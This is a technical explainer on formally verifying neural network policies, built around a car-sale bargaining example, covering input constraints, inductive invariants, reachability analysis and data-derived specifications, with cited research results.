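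Some verifiers already represent sets this way. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the image, or shadow, of a higher-dimensional cube under a linear map. Because each set inside the network is an image of the same cube, the method can trace an unsafe output back to the inputs that might cause it. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot equal the triangular set x ≤ y. Cutting the cube with linear inequalities before mapping it allows the image to be any bounded polytope.

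No such generator exists for yes/no inputs, because a ReLU network is continuous. If it can output both 0 and 1 as its inputs vary over a box, it can also output everything in between. A benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an extra output instead. Its networks encode logic puzzles whose variables must be 0 or 1, and each network's extra output is positive whenever an input is neither. The query requires this output to be zero or less. For a single input d between 0 and 1, the extra output could be d − max(0, 2d − 1), which is 0 at both ends and reaches 0.5 in the middle.

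Handwritten generators are exact because someone has worked out the rule they express, which is not generally true of generators learned from recorded negotiations.

### Which constraints are safe to add

Every added inequality makes the property easier to prove and the proof narrower. Before adding one, the seller needs to know why it holds.

Some constraints are true by definition. The highest bid so far is never below the latest bid, because the code that finds the highest bid includes the latest one. Anyone who can read that code can check this, and no bid a buyer makes can violate it.

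Other constraints hold because the protocol enforces them. If the web form rejects any bid lower than the last, the policy never receives one. TERMS-Bench similarly guarantees rising bids in its simulated negotiations. But such a constraint holds only if the software enforces it correctly on every route to the policy. If a colleague later adds a phone app without the check, the old proof is still mathematically valid but no longer covers some sales.

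The remaining constraints describe what buyers usually do. Most buyers don't lower their bids, and most don't open at a tenth of the asking price. If the encoding and the protocol work as intended, only these constraints can exclude inputs that the network could actually receive.

The inequality x ≤ y can belong to any of these groups. It is true by definition if y is the highest bid so far. If y is the latest bid and x the previous one, it is a rule if the form rejects lower bids and a habit if it doesn't. The query is identical in each case, so the reason for the constraint has to be recorded elsewhere. Asking what would happen if a buyer tried to break the constraint helps tell the groups apart. The buyer has no way to break a definition, the program rejects a bid that breaks a rule, and the policy receives a bid that breaks a habit.

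A seller can turn a habit into a rule by changing the form, although they may lose some sales as a result. A buyer who finds rust during the inspection has a good reason to lower their bid, and may leave if the form doesn't allow it.

Many natural constraints are not linear. The average of five bids is linear in the bids because the divisor is fixed. But if a policy reads the latest bid b, the average bid a, and their ratio r, these must satisfy r × a = b, which multiplies two inputs. A policy that reads a weight, a value, and the utility that is their product also needs a constraint that multiplies two inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 includes multiplication, so the seller can write these constraints, but a tool may report that it doesn't support them. The grammar has no division or powers, so it offers no direct way to write a payoff that shrinks exponentially with time.

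One solution is to enclose the product. If w and v both lie between 0 and 1 and u = w × v, then these linear inequalities always hold:

u ≥ 0, u ≥ w + v − 1, u ≤ w, u ≤ v

The inequalities allow more than the exact product. At w = v = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but they allow anything from 0 to 0.5. This only makes the input set too wide, so it can add spurious counterexamples but can't leave any situation unchecked. The other solution is to move the calculation into the network. The power-grid benchmark does this with sines and cosines, because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions.

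### Throwing out counterexamples one at a time

Running the verifier on the box and excluding each impossible counterexample barely works for continuous inputs, though a seller who has not written down all the constraints in advance may prefer it. Excluding the point t = 1, x = 1, y = 0 leaves its neighbours, such as t = 1, x = 0.999, y = 0.

Excluding a small cube around each counterexample is not much better. The small policy breaks the threshold on about 5 percent of the box. A cube with sides of 0.01 has a volume of one millionth, so the seller would need at least 49,000 rounds to clear the region. Each hole also complicates the set, since in three dimensions it takes six boxes to describe a box with a smaller box cut out of its interior. The single inequality x ≤ y removes all of these counterexamples.

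It therefore makes more sense to treat a counterexample as a hint about a missing constraint. Some tools can provide more than one counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV can construct the complete set when it runs an exact analysis. For the small policy, this set contains the inputs where t + max(0, x − y) > 4/3. Since t is at most 1, x exceeds y by more than 1/3 in every counterexample, which points directly to the missing constraint.

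Choosing rules in response to counterexamples is dangerous. Counterexamples appear where the policy is weak, so a seller who keeps excluding them until the proof succeeds removes the policy's weak spots from the input set. With y as the latest bid, the verifier might return t = 1, x = 0.7, y = 0.1, and a busy engineer might decide that no buyer would behave like that. The engineer would then exclude the trick that gets the car for $12,300. A rule is more trustworthy if its justification refers only to the encoding and the protocol, and would apply equally to a policy that had passed verification.

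Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often people would dismiss a verifier's counterexamples. They used image classifiers, for which a counterexample is a slightly altered picture that gets a new label. They called it a false positive if an expert would accept the new label, such as "6" for a badly drawn 0 that also looks like a 6. Since nobody could inspect thousands of pictures, they used a panel of nine other networks in place of the expert for handwritten digits.

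For one digit network, the panel classed 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, or 6.9 percent. Afzal and colleagues then checked all 695 by hand and found that 13 of the 48 were genuine errors and 44 of the other 647 were false positives. That makes 79 false positives in total, or 11.4 percent. (The paper gives 12.86 percent, which doesn't match its counts.) When they changed the query to accept any label that the panel had given the original picture, the rate fell to 3.2 percent.

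These rates don't carry over to a price threshold. Somebody could feed any of the altered digits to the network, and the dispute was about the right answer. The right answer isn't in dispute when the ask is $12,300 and the minimum is $12,500. The panel's error rate does carry over. A seller might use a second model to sort counterexamples into real and impossible ones. If it did as well as this panel, about a quarter of the counterexamples it dismissed as impossible would be real.

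The organisers of VNN-COMP check only whether a counterexample lies in the declared set and breaks the property. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on both checks. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes the question by enlarging the set. One tool could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample from just outside the set, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers put the result in a separate class. It earns full points, but they don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

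For the car seller, a tolerance of 0.0001 on x ≤ y would let the latest bid exceed the highest bid by 25 cents. That hardly matters for this policy, but it could for one whose output changes sharply when x passes y. The new rule also treats constraints differently depending on where the seller puts them. A yes/no constraint in the input assertions gets no tolerance, but if the network enforces it through an extra output, as in the logic puzzles, a sale with 0.00005 of a set of winter tyres could be assigned to the separate class. Neither version of the rule tests whether anyone could deliver the input.

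### Auctions, where a box is right

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid per item and can choose any number in the permitted range. The network's inputs are the bids themselves, with no running maxima or averages derived from them, so a box is exactly the set of inputs the network can receive.

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, were the first to verify auctions of this kind run by neural networks. Their networks take all the bids as input and output who gets what and how much each bidder pays. The property to verify is that bidders can't gain by lying about an item's value. They define a bidder's *regret* as the most the bidder could gain by bidding untruthfully while the other bids stay fixed.

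The verifier computes an upper limit on this regret over every bid that one bidder could make, which is a two-dimensional box when there are two items. But the proof holds for only one valuation profile, a list of what each bidder thinks each item is worth. Curry and colleagues repeated the calculation for 1,000 random profiles, and for 250 in larger auctions with up to three bidders and three items, but proved nothing about other profiles. One obstacle is that a bidder's utility multiplies the chance of winning an item by its value, which is linear if the value is fixed but a product of two unknowns if the value varies too.

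Even so, the proofs found more regret than testing did. In one auction with two bidders and two items, where the highest possible utility is 2, a standard search for profitable lies found an average regret of 0.008, while the certified average was 0.013. In a few profiles the certified regret was around 0.1.

Later work covers every profile, though only for simpler auctions. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, study the sale of a single item. Here, a result by Roger Myerson reduces the question to whether a winner who raises their bid still wins. This condition does not multiply valuations by anything. The query contains two copies of the network, which receive the same bids except that bidder i bids bᵢ in one and bᵢ′ in the other. The declared set is a box in which every bid lies between 0 and 1,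 plus one linear constraint, bᵢ ≤ bᵢ′, which holds by definition because bᵢ′ is the raised bid.

If no solution exists in which a bidder wins with bᵢ but loses with a higher bid bᵢ′, the auction is strategy-proof for every possible set of bids. When the verifier does find a solution, Guo and colleagues can use it as training data and penalize the violation. Every counterexample is relevant because bidders could submit those bids. The method needs very small networks, and the experiments stop at five bidders, but the loss of revenue was small. With two bidders, the auctions earned on average 0.26 percent less than an upper limit that no strategy-proof auction can be sure of reaching, and with five, 0.87 percent less.

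Proofs remain unusual in this field. According to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), researchers generally judge learned auctions by economic quantities calculated from their outputs.

A bargaining policy can have the same advantage as the auction if it reads raw bids instead of quantities derived from them. Suppose the program sends the latest bid x and the highest earlier bid b, and a fixed first layer of the network calculates the highest bid so far as y = x + max(0, b − x). If buyers may bid anything between 0 and 1 in any order, every combination of x and b is allowed, so the seller can use a box as the input set without adding the constraint x ≤ y. The box still contains earlier bids that the seller would have accepted. A rule about bids alone can't exclude them, because which bids the seller accepts depends on the policy.

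## Limiting the set to histories a negotiation can reach

The seller's program accepts any bid at or above its current ask, so a refused bid must have been below the ask at the time. In the running example, the ask never exceeds 0.8, so the previous bid, x, must be below 0.8. Adding this constraint to the box raises the lowest ask from 0.2 to just over 0.26, or $12,150. The policy is still unsafe, but a buyer could get very close to this new minimum.

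A policy's inputs depend more directly on the policy when it reads its own earlier asks, as an agent in TERMS-Bench can do from its negotiation log. The network that the seller wants to verify then produces part of its own input, so it helps determine which inputs it can receive.

### Induction over rounds

A *state* is everything the next round depends on, such as the last few bids and asks and the time left. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of moves the protocol allows leads to it from the start of the negotiation. Ideally, the declared set would contain exactly the reachable states.

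Take a policy that reads only its last ask, a:

next ask = 0.08 + 0.8a

The policy opens at 0.9 ($13,750), and the threshold is again 0.4 ($12,500). If the declared set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, the policy fails because its lowest next ask is 0.08 ($11,700), at a = 0. Its actual asks are 0.9, 0.8, 0.72, 0.656 and so on. After n rounds the ask is 0.4 + 0.5·0.8ⁿ, which approaches 0.4 but never reaches it.

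Listing these asks one by one would never finish unless the negotiation had a round limit. Induction replaces the list with two checks. First, the opening ask, 0.9, is at least 0.4. Second, if one ask is at least 0.4, the next is at least 0.08 + 0.8·0.4 = 0.4. Every ask is therefore at least 0.4. The second check assumes the bound for one round and proves it for the next, so the argument isn't circular.

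The condition "the last ask was at least 0.4" is an *inductive invariant*, meaning that it holds at the start and, whenever it holds in one round, it also holds in the next. A verifier can check the second part with an ordinary query in which the declared set is the interval from 0.4 to 1 and the output must be at least 0.4. The interval still contains asks that the policy never makes, such as 0.85, but they don't make the check fail here.

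The second check has no margin when the last ask is exactly 0.4, so rounding could make it fail. But if rounding lowers each ask by at most ε, the ask can never fall more than 5ε below 0.4, because each round also shrinks the accumulated error by a fifth.

### When the threshold is too weak an assumption

A second policy reads its last two asks, a₀ and then a₁:

next ask = 1.5a₁ − 0.5a₀

The asks start at 1 and 0.8, then fall to 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625. Each concession is half the previous one, so the asks approach 0.6 ($13,000), well above the threshold.

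The simple invariant now fails. If both asks only have to be at least 0.4, they could be 1 and 0.4, and the next ask would be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 ($11,750). This counterexample is spurious, since the policy never cuts its price from $14,000 to $12,500 in a single round. The invariant has to rule out such a sudden cut:

a₀ ≥ a₁ and 2a₁ − a₀ ≥ 0.4

Together, these two conditions imply the threshold, because 2a₁ ≥ 0.4 + a₀ ≥ 0.4 + a₁, so a₁ ≥ 0.4. They hold at the start, where 2·0.8 − 1 = 0.6. To see that they survive a round, write a₂ for the next ask. Then

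a₁ − a₂ = 0.5(a₀ − a₁)

2a₂ − a₁ = 2a₁ − a₀

The first equation implies that the asks never rise. The second implies that 2a₁ − a₀ never changes, so it stays at 0.6. A stronger invariant provides a stronger assumption for the induction step but also requires proving a stronger claim, and here the assumption is enough to prove it.

The invariant that works is a triangle with a slanted side, which covers 9 percent of the unit square. No box could have replaced it. Let l be the lowest a₁ in a box that contains the starting pair, so l is at most 0.8. The box also contains the pair a₀ = 1, a₁ = l, and the next ask after that pair is 1.5l − 0.5, which is lower than l. The box therefore has to extend further down, and the same argument applies to the larger box.

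One way to find the invariant is to work backwards from asks below the 0.4 threshold. The next ask is below it if 1.5a₁ − 0.5a₀ < 0.4, the one after that if 1.75a₁ − 0.75a₀ < 0.4, and the third if 1.875a₁ − 0.875a₀ < 0.4. The coefficients approach 2 and −1, which gives the condition in the invariant.

Nobody can read off the pattern like this with a real network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an automated search in which a learner proposes an invariant, often a second neural network, and a verifier checks it. Any counterexample goes back to the learner as training data. The method works on a surprising range of problems. But Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that such certificates are often hard to compute in practice, and a failed search doesn't show that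 the policy is unsafe.

### A car that stays on the road

Daggitt and colleagues published an example of the method, the car controller on which they demonstrated Vehicle. The car drives in a crosswind along a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step, the network receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

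While the car is on the road, it is at most 3 metres from the centre, so both readings are within 3.25. For every current reading x and previous reading y in that range, the network must satisfy

|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The number follows from the model's equations. The car's next position equals f(x, y) + 2x − y, plus sensor errors that add up to at most 0.75, plus a wind shift of at most 1. The total is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road.

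Daggitt and colleagues prove the rest in the proof assistant Agda, by induction over the list of observations, each consisting of a wind shift and a sensor error. The neural network verifier only has to check the inequality over a box of readings, without modelling wind or time.

The proof covers every sequence of wind shifts within the limit, including the one an enemy of the driver would choose. The method therefore suits bargaining, where the buyer takes the place of the wind. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario because the dynamics of a real car are far more complicated. A negotiation is easier to model because its dynamics are mostly bookkeeping, such as moving the latest ask into the slot for the previous one, with no physics to approximate.

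Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, repeated the car proof in four proof assistants and then turned to a device that doses patients with the antibiotic vancomycin. The device's network resembles a policy that takes its own earlier asks as input, because one of the network's five inputs is the patient's drug concentration, which depends on every dose the network has chosen so far.

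Here the invariant is that the concentration never exceeds a critical level. It follows by induction on the number of doses if the network always chooses a dose whose peak, added to the current concentration, stays within that level, and if each dose peaks before the next is given. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the proof takes about 1,200 lines. The team trained this network to meet the condition on doses, mainly to show that some network could, so the result gives little evidence about whether networks trained only to dose well would meet it.

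A seller could work in the same order by choosing a simple invariant first and then training the policy to preserve it. This should be easier for a seller than for a driver, because a seller whose last ask was above the threshold can always repeat it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car may already be going too fast for its brakes to prevent a crash. In control, even working out which states still have a safe way forward is a research problem. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the full set of these states from inside and outside with unions of intervals.

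### Computing the reachable states

If nobody can find an invariant, a tool can compute the reachable states directly. It passes a set of starting states through the network and the rules for the next state, encloses the result in a simple shape, and repeats. Kresse and colleagues use boxes. If the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones, further rounds add no new states, and the property holds for ever. Otherwise, the result covers only the rounds the tool has computed.

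Negotiations often need only a limited number of rounds. Chang's negotiators had 20, and Daggitt and colleagues say that reachability tools can sometimes handle a few hundred steps. A large state or a wide starting set causes more difficulty than the number of rounds.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control benchmarks with at most 12 state variables. One tool, CORA, verified a quadrotor with 12 variables over 50 control steps in 33 seconds. It failed on a spacecraft with only four variables, because the computed set kept growing although simulated flights looked stable. It verified a cart that balances a pole only after the range of each starting variable was reduced to 40 percent of its original width. Training also affected how long verification took. CORA needed 412 seconds for a robot controller with standard training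 and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points.

Akinwande and colleagues combine the forward calculation with a backward one from the unsafe states. For a vehicle model with four variables and 50 steps, the forward calculation alone took between 19 and 49 minutes, depending on the network. When the last three steps were calculated backward, it took four to seven minutes to prove that the vehicle avoids the unsafe states. For an aircraft model with six variables, ten steps still took about an hour.

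Akinwande and colleagues also encode several steps as a single problem. A seller could do the same by making one copy of the policy for each round and feeding each copy the asks from the earlier ones. The buyer's bids are then the only free inputs. For 20 rounds, they form a 20-dimensional box, restricted by the condition that each refused bid was below the ask at the time. Every remaining point is a history the buyer and this policy could produce together, so the declared set is exact. However, the combined network is 20 times as large as the original, and Akinwande and colleagues never encoded more than ten steps at once.

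The approximations can also raise false alarms. Kresse and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car that behaved safely in 1,000 sampled runs, but their reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space made it provably safe, and the repair took 42 seconds. Sampled runs almost never visited several of those regions. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the boxes may have been too loose, and the experiment doesn't show which.

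Any change to a policy can change which states it reaches. Kresse and colleagues therefore restart the analysis from the earliest affected step after each repair. A seller who retrains the policy on last month's sales would have to do the same. With a handwritten invariant, the seller only has to rerun the query for the induction step, although the new policy may fail it.

### Letting the buyer do anything the protocol allows

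Neither of the two recurrences above depends on the buyer. Suppose that a third policy also reads the latest bid, b:

next ask = 0.08 + 0.7a + 0.1b

The car is advertised with "no offers below $12,500", so an engineer limits b to at least 0.4. If the last ask was at least 0.4, the next is at least 0.08 + 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.4, and the induction succeeds. But unless the web form enforces the limit, a buyer can keep bidding $11,500 (b = 0). After the opening ask of 0.9, the policy's next asks are then 0.71, 0.577, 0.484, 0.419 and 0.373. The last of these is $12,433, and repeating the same bid can bring the ask down to nearly $12,167.

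VerticalCAS, one of the benchmarks in Sasaki and colleagues' report, shows how much such an assumption can matter. Every second, it advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft. It chooses among nine networks based on its previous advice, so its output becomes part of its next state. The pilot then picks one of up to three accelerations. Whatever the pilot picks, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the other after each of ten steps.

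Some tools can't handle all the choices efficiently, so the organisers let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. When the aircraft's initial descent rate was 22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the system under the first assumption and found a violation under the second.

Even the second assumption may be too optimistic. The worst choice for the next second may not be the worst over ten seconds, because it also affects later advice. In the running example, the buyer who got the car for $12,300 had to open with a high bid that did not lower the ask by itself. Simulating a buyer that always chooses the bid with the best immediate effect would not favor that opening.

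The issue does not arise in the cruise-control test in Kresse and colleagues' paper, because the car in front drives at a constant speed. Under that assumption, all five repaired controllers were provably safe for unlimited time. Bargaining would be just as easy to handle if the buyer never reacted.

### Memory and restarts

An invariant needs a short description of the state. The dosing device has one because earlier doses matter only through the concentration they leave behind. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it every round. The invariant "the last ask was at least 0.4" is too weak for such a network, since two negotiations with the same last ask can have different hidden states and lead to different next asks. The invariant would have to specify which hidden states are possible, and the numbers in a hidden state have no agreed meaning.

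*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) supports recurrent networks and can analyze time series of varying length, up to a fixed bound. Because exact analysis can become intractable for large networks, it also offers a mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Like a test on typical inputs, this mode offers little protection against a buyer who looks for exceptions to the guarantee.

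For a language model, the state is the whole transcript, including the model's own messages. It grows every round, and a remark in the first message can affect the price in the last. No single number summarizes this state the way the drug concentration does.

An invariant is only as reliable as the description of the protocol behind it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful abstractions of the environment among the current challenges for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Chang used. In a negotiation, an ordinary bug can make the description wrong. Suppose the program loses the stored last ask when the connection drops and sends 0 in its place. The first policy then asks for 0.08, or $11,700, and a buyer who notices can trigger the bug again by reloading the page.

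The induction step is still correct in that case, but the proof starts from an opening ask of 0.9, and the reloaded session doesn't. To cover such sessions, the seller has to check the invariant for every way a session can begin, including restarts, transfers from another channel and sessions that resume after a software update.

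## Input sets built around recorded negotiations

A proof by induction requires an accurate description of the protocol. A seller without such a description may still have records of thousands of past sales, and can build the declared set from each recorded input and all inputs close to it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) calls this practice "data as specification", and most work on neural network verification follows it.

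### Balls around recorded inputs

The neighbourhood of a recorded input **c** usually contains every input that differs from it by at most ε in each coordinate:

B(**c**, ε) = { **x** : |xₖ − cₖ| ≤ ε for every k }

Researchers call this set a ball, although it has the shape of a cube. The verifier answers one query per ball, and the declared set is the union of the balls that pass. To estimate how many future negotiations this set will contain, the seller can hold back some records and count:

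coverage = (held-back records inside at least one verified ball) / (all held-back records)

Building input sets around recorded examples suits image classifiers. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a 7, but if one picture shows a 7, a picture that looks the same to a person should get the same label. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) makes this argument for using balls around known examples, because a full specification is often impossible to write in such settings, while robustness around those examples is still well defined. A seller with a fixed threshold already has a full specification, so a recorded negotiation only suggests which inputs to check.

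Small balls are also quick to verify, because few ReLUs can switch on or off within one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) saves more time by verifying several balls together. It groups balls whose centres activate nearly the same neurons, so that merging them adds few neurons that could be either on or off.

The small policy that reads the previous bid x and the latest bid y breaks the threshold wherever t + max(0, x − y) exceeds 4/3. Suppose no buyer in the records ever lowered a bid, so x ≤ y in every record. In a ball of radius 1/6 around a record, x can then exceed y by at most 1/3. Since t can't exceed 1, the ask stays at or above 0.4 in every ball. The verifier therefore approves every ball, even though the policy breaks the threshold on inputs outside them.

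Even with a generous radius of 1/6, which lets each bid vary by $417 in either direction, the largest drop in any of these balls is $833. The buyer who drops from $13,250 to $11,750 at the deadline is therefore outside all of them, and the policy's asking price for that buyer is still $12,300.

### How much the balls cover

Geng and colleagues measured the gaps between balls on a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The largest ball radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and even the two most similar images of each digit were further apart than that.

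Larger balls contain counterexamples. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image was 0.53 away, but the network labeled an altered copy of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. No ball around the training image can therefore reach the test image and still pass verification. Balls around the training images covered none of the test images.

Recorded examples would cover the possible inputs much better for a bargaining policy with three inputs than for images with 784 pixels. The distance between two images is set by the pixel where they differ most, so two images are close only if all 784 pixels are close. With three inputs, 1,000 balls of radius 0.05 can fill the whole unit box, so a few thousand records might cover most of what buyers usually do.

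With longer histories, coverage depends on how buyers bid. If a policy reads the last ten bids and buyers may bid in any order, covering the box takes ten billion balls of that size. If bids never fall, 92,378 well-placed balls are enough. A seller with many recorded negotiations could therefore cover nearly all the histories in which bids never fall, while leaving almost all other histories uncovered.

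### Sets defined by active neurons

Geng and colleagues propose describing the set by what happens inside the network. Two images of a 1 may differ in many pixels and still switch on mostly the same neurons. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on all recorded inputs of one class and count how often each ReLU neuron is on, meaning that its output is positive.
2. List a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the inputs, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. Leave the other neurons free.
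3. Declare the set of all inputs, recorded or not, that match both lists. The lists together form a *neural activation pattern*.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that every input in this set gets the right label.

In the smallest example, a network with six neurons sorts points in the plane. Across the ten green points, five neurons each stayed in one state and the sixth varied, so the pattern fixes those five and leaves the sixth free. Fixing neurons also makes verification easier, because the verifier no longer has to check both states of each one.

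The choice of δ affects both how many images the pattern matches and whether every input in the set gets the same label. For the digit 1, the pattern with δ = 1 matched 1,124 of 1,135 test images, but the set was too wide. Even the part of it within 0.2 of a single image contained pictures that the network labelled 0, 2, 8 or 9. With δ = 0.99, the pattern matched 959 test images, or 84 percent, and the verifier proved that every input in the set gets the label 1. The match rate is below 99 percent because δ applies to each neuron separately, while an image has to satisfy hundreds of conditions at once. The 84 percent figure applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it for the whole collection.

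Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, widen these sets by removing conditions. They drop the condition on one neuron at a time, rerun the verifier, and leave the condition out if the proof still succeeds. They tested this on a table of tumour measurements, which resembles a list of bids and dates more than a photograph does. For one of the two diagnoses, the pattern shrank from 102 neurons to 31, and its coverage of new cases rose from 81 to 95 percent. For the other, coverage rose from 80 to 94 percent. Coverage reached 97 to 99 percent on the three digits they report in detail.

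Coverage was much lower when the researchers measured it over a region instead of a sample of cases. In one slice of the inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, they mapped the region where the right advice is a weak left turn. Balls around three reference points covered 4 percent of that region. A pattern learned from the entire region covered 26 percent, and removing unnecessary conditions raised this to 32 percent. The tumour and aircraft networks are too different for a direct comparison. Still, covering a high share of sampled cases clearly does not guarantee covering a high share of possible inputs, and a buyer can choose any possible input.

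### What the pattern would be for a seller

The small policy has a single ReLU, which is on when x > y, meaning the buyer has lowered the bid. If at most 1 percent of buyers in the records did this, then with δ = 0.99 the neuron goes on the "off" list, and the declared set is every input with x ≤ y. The verifier proves that the ask never falls below $12,750 on this set. The set covers at least 99 percent of the recorded buyers but excludes every buyer who lowers a bid.

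The method has introduced the same constraint that an engineer might have added out of habit. Because nobody had to type it in, colleagues had less opportunity to ask why it was there.

Removing unnecessary conditions doesn't help here. If the neuron is free, the set becomes the whole box and the proof fails, so the neuron stays in the pattern. This will happen with larger policies too. A neuron remains in a minimal pattern only if the verifier can't complete the proof without it, usually because freeing it would admit a counterexample. Excluding counterexamples is the purpose for an image classifier, since most of them are tampered pictures, but for a seller the excluded inputs may come from real customers.

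A buyer would also struggle to read the set. "The latest bid is at least as high as the previous one" is clear, but only because this policy has one neuron. In a deeper network, a condition on a late neuron depends on the states of many earlier ones. Geng and colleagues leave translating patterns into readable form to future research. Until that is done, a buyer must run the seller's network to check whether a sequence of bids belongs to the set. The set also changes whenever the seller retrains the policy, even if the market and the protocol stay the same.

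### Rules for network traffic

People trying to get past software that detects network intrusions choose their inputs to do so. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call certified intrusion detection the closest template for their field, which has similar opponents. It is also a reasonable template for bargaining.

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads the sizes, timing, directions and flags of the first packets in a connection, plus the time since the same two machines last connected. Flood and colleagues wrote the input sets from knowledge of how network traffic works. Under one rule, a normal connection opens with a 52-byte packet going out, a 52-byte packet coming back and a 40-byte packet going out, each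 with particular flags. Other rules specify which combinations of size and timing the detector must classify as an attack.

They then used the verifier to refine the rules. When it returned a counterexample, a person checked whether real traffic could produce it. A connection can't have a negative duration, for example, so a rule that allowed one needed another condition. They excluded inputs because real traffic couldn't produce them, not because the detector handled them badly. Some sets took more than 40 rounds of refinement.

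Flood and colleagues also had to make less safe exclusions to limit computing time. Ten packets, each going in or out, have 1,024 possible combinations of directions. They kept only four of these combinations, which together accounted for about 60 percent of the attacks in the training data, reducing the number of checks to 16.

The rules for attacks worked well on data from other sources. For attacks that flood a server with requests, the verified rules covered 66 percent of the training examples and 83 percent of the test examples. For attacks that guess passwords, they covered 41 and 57 percent. The rules for harmless traffic covered far less of it, 2 percent in the flooding test, partly because they described only a few kinds.

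Flood and colleagues also used the rules to generate extra training data. On a later dataset, this raised the detector's F1 score, which penalizes missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.56 to 0.91. When they instead trained a detector to be robust within a ball of radius 0.1 around each training input, and verified that robustness, it scored 0.58, barely above the original 0.56. Verified robustness around the recorded data therefore added very little, and the gain came from the experts' knowledge of traffic.

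Zaro (2026) measured the same gap more carefully in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. He had planned to use altered copies of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, but dropped the plan because the detectors handled the two so differently. Two of his four detectors consist of decision trees, for which a solver can check a ball exactly. Both provably caught at least 99.8 percent of known attacks, even when the attacker could change 42 features by up to 0.2 each on a standardised scale.

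Zaro then retrained the detectors without one family of attacks and tested them on that family. One of the two caught 76 percent of the unfamiliar attacks on average, and the other caught 40 percent. His two neural networks, which had withstood more than 90 percent of his altered attacks, caught 26 and 23 percent.

A bargaining policy has an easier task than a detector, since it only has to hold its price and doesn't have to recognise anything new. But the two tree-based detectors were almost equally robust around known attacks, yet one caught nearly twice as many new attacks as the other, so their certificates could not be used to predict which would handle new attacks better.

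### When the buyer picks the next case

Suppose the verified balls contain 99 percent of the seller's held-back records. With bids between $11,500 and $14,000, the small policy's asks never fall more than $350 below the threshold. So if future buyers behave like past ones, the other 1 percent costs at most $3.50 a sale on average.

A buyer who knows about the withdrawn bid can take nearly the whole $350 every time. The 99 percent figure describes earlier buyers and doesn't limit what this one will do. Kekatos and colleagues identify the same weakness in certificates generally, since a sound certificate can still fail if its set isn't the one the adversary uses.

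Even an input set that covers 100 percent of the recorded negotiations could miss situations that arise under the new policy. If human salespeople handled the past sales, buyers had little reason to withdraw a high bid at the last minute, because a person would probably have taken offence instead of cutting the price. The new policy rewards this tactic, so buyers may start to use it as soon as the seller switches the policy on.

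A seller who wants to show buyers the proof must also show them the declared set. If the set consists of balls, this reveals their centres, which are other customers' bids.

The seller can still use the records for the inputs that buyers don't control. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes rectangles around data points, with a separate width for each input. Suppose a larger policy also takes the car's age, mileage and the number of similar cars in stock as inputs. The seller could keep these close to their recorded values and let the bids and their timing take any value the web form accepts. The small policy would fail this check at every record, as it should, because each rectangle would contain the withdrawn bid.

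### Where narrow sets are still useful

Checking balls around records is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. Suppose one buyer, with 95 percent of the time gone, lowered a bid from $12,750 to $12,125. The policy responds with an ask of $12,600, so a test on this record passes. A ball of radius 0.05 around the record also contains a buyer who drops from $12,875 to $12,000 at the deadline. That buyer gets an ask of $12,487.50, and the verifier reports a counterexample. The ask is only $12.50 too low, but the counterexample looks like an ordinary negotiation, so people are unlikely to dismiss it as impossible. A single unusual record can be enough to expose the fault, provided the seller checks unusual records as well as typical ones.

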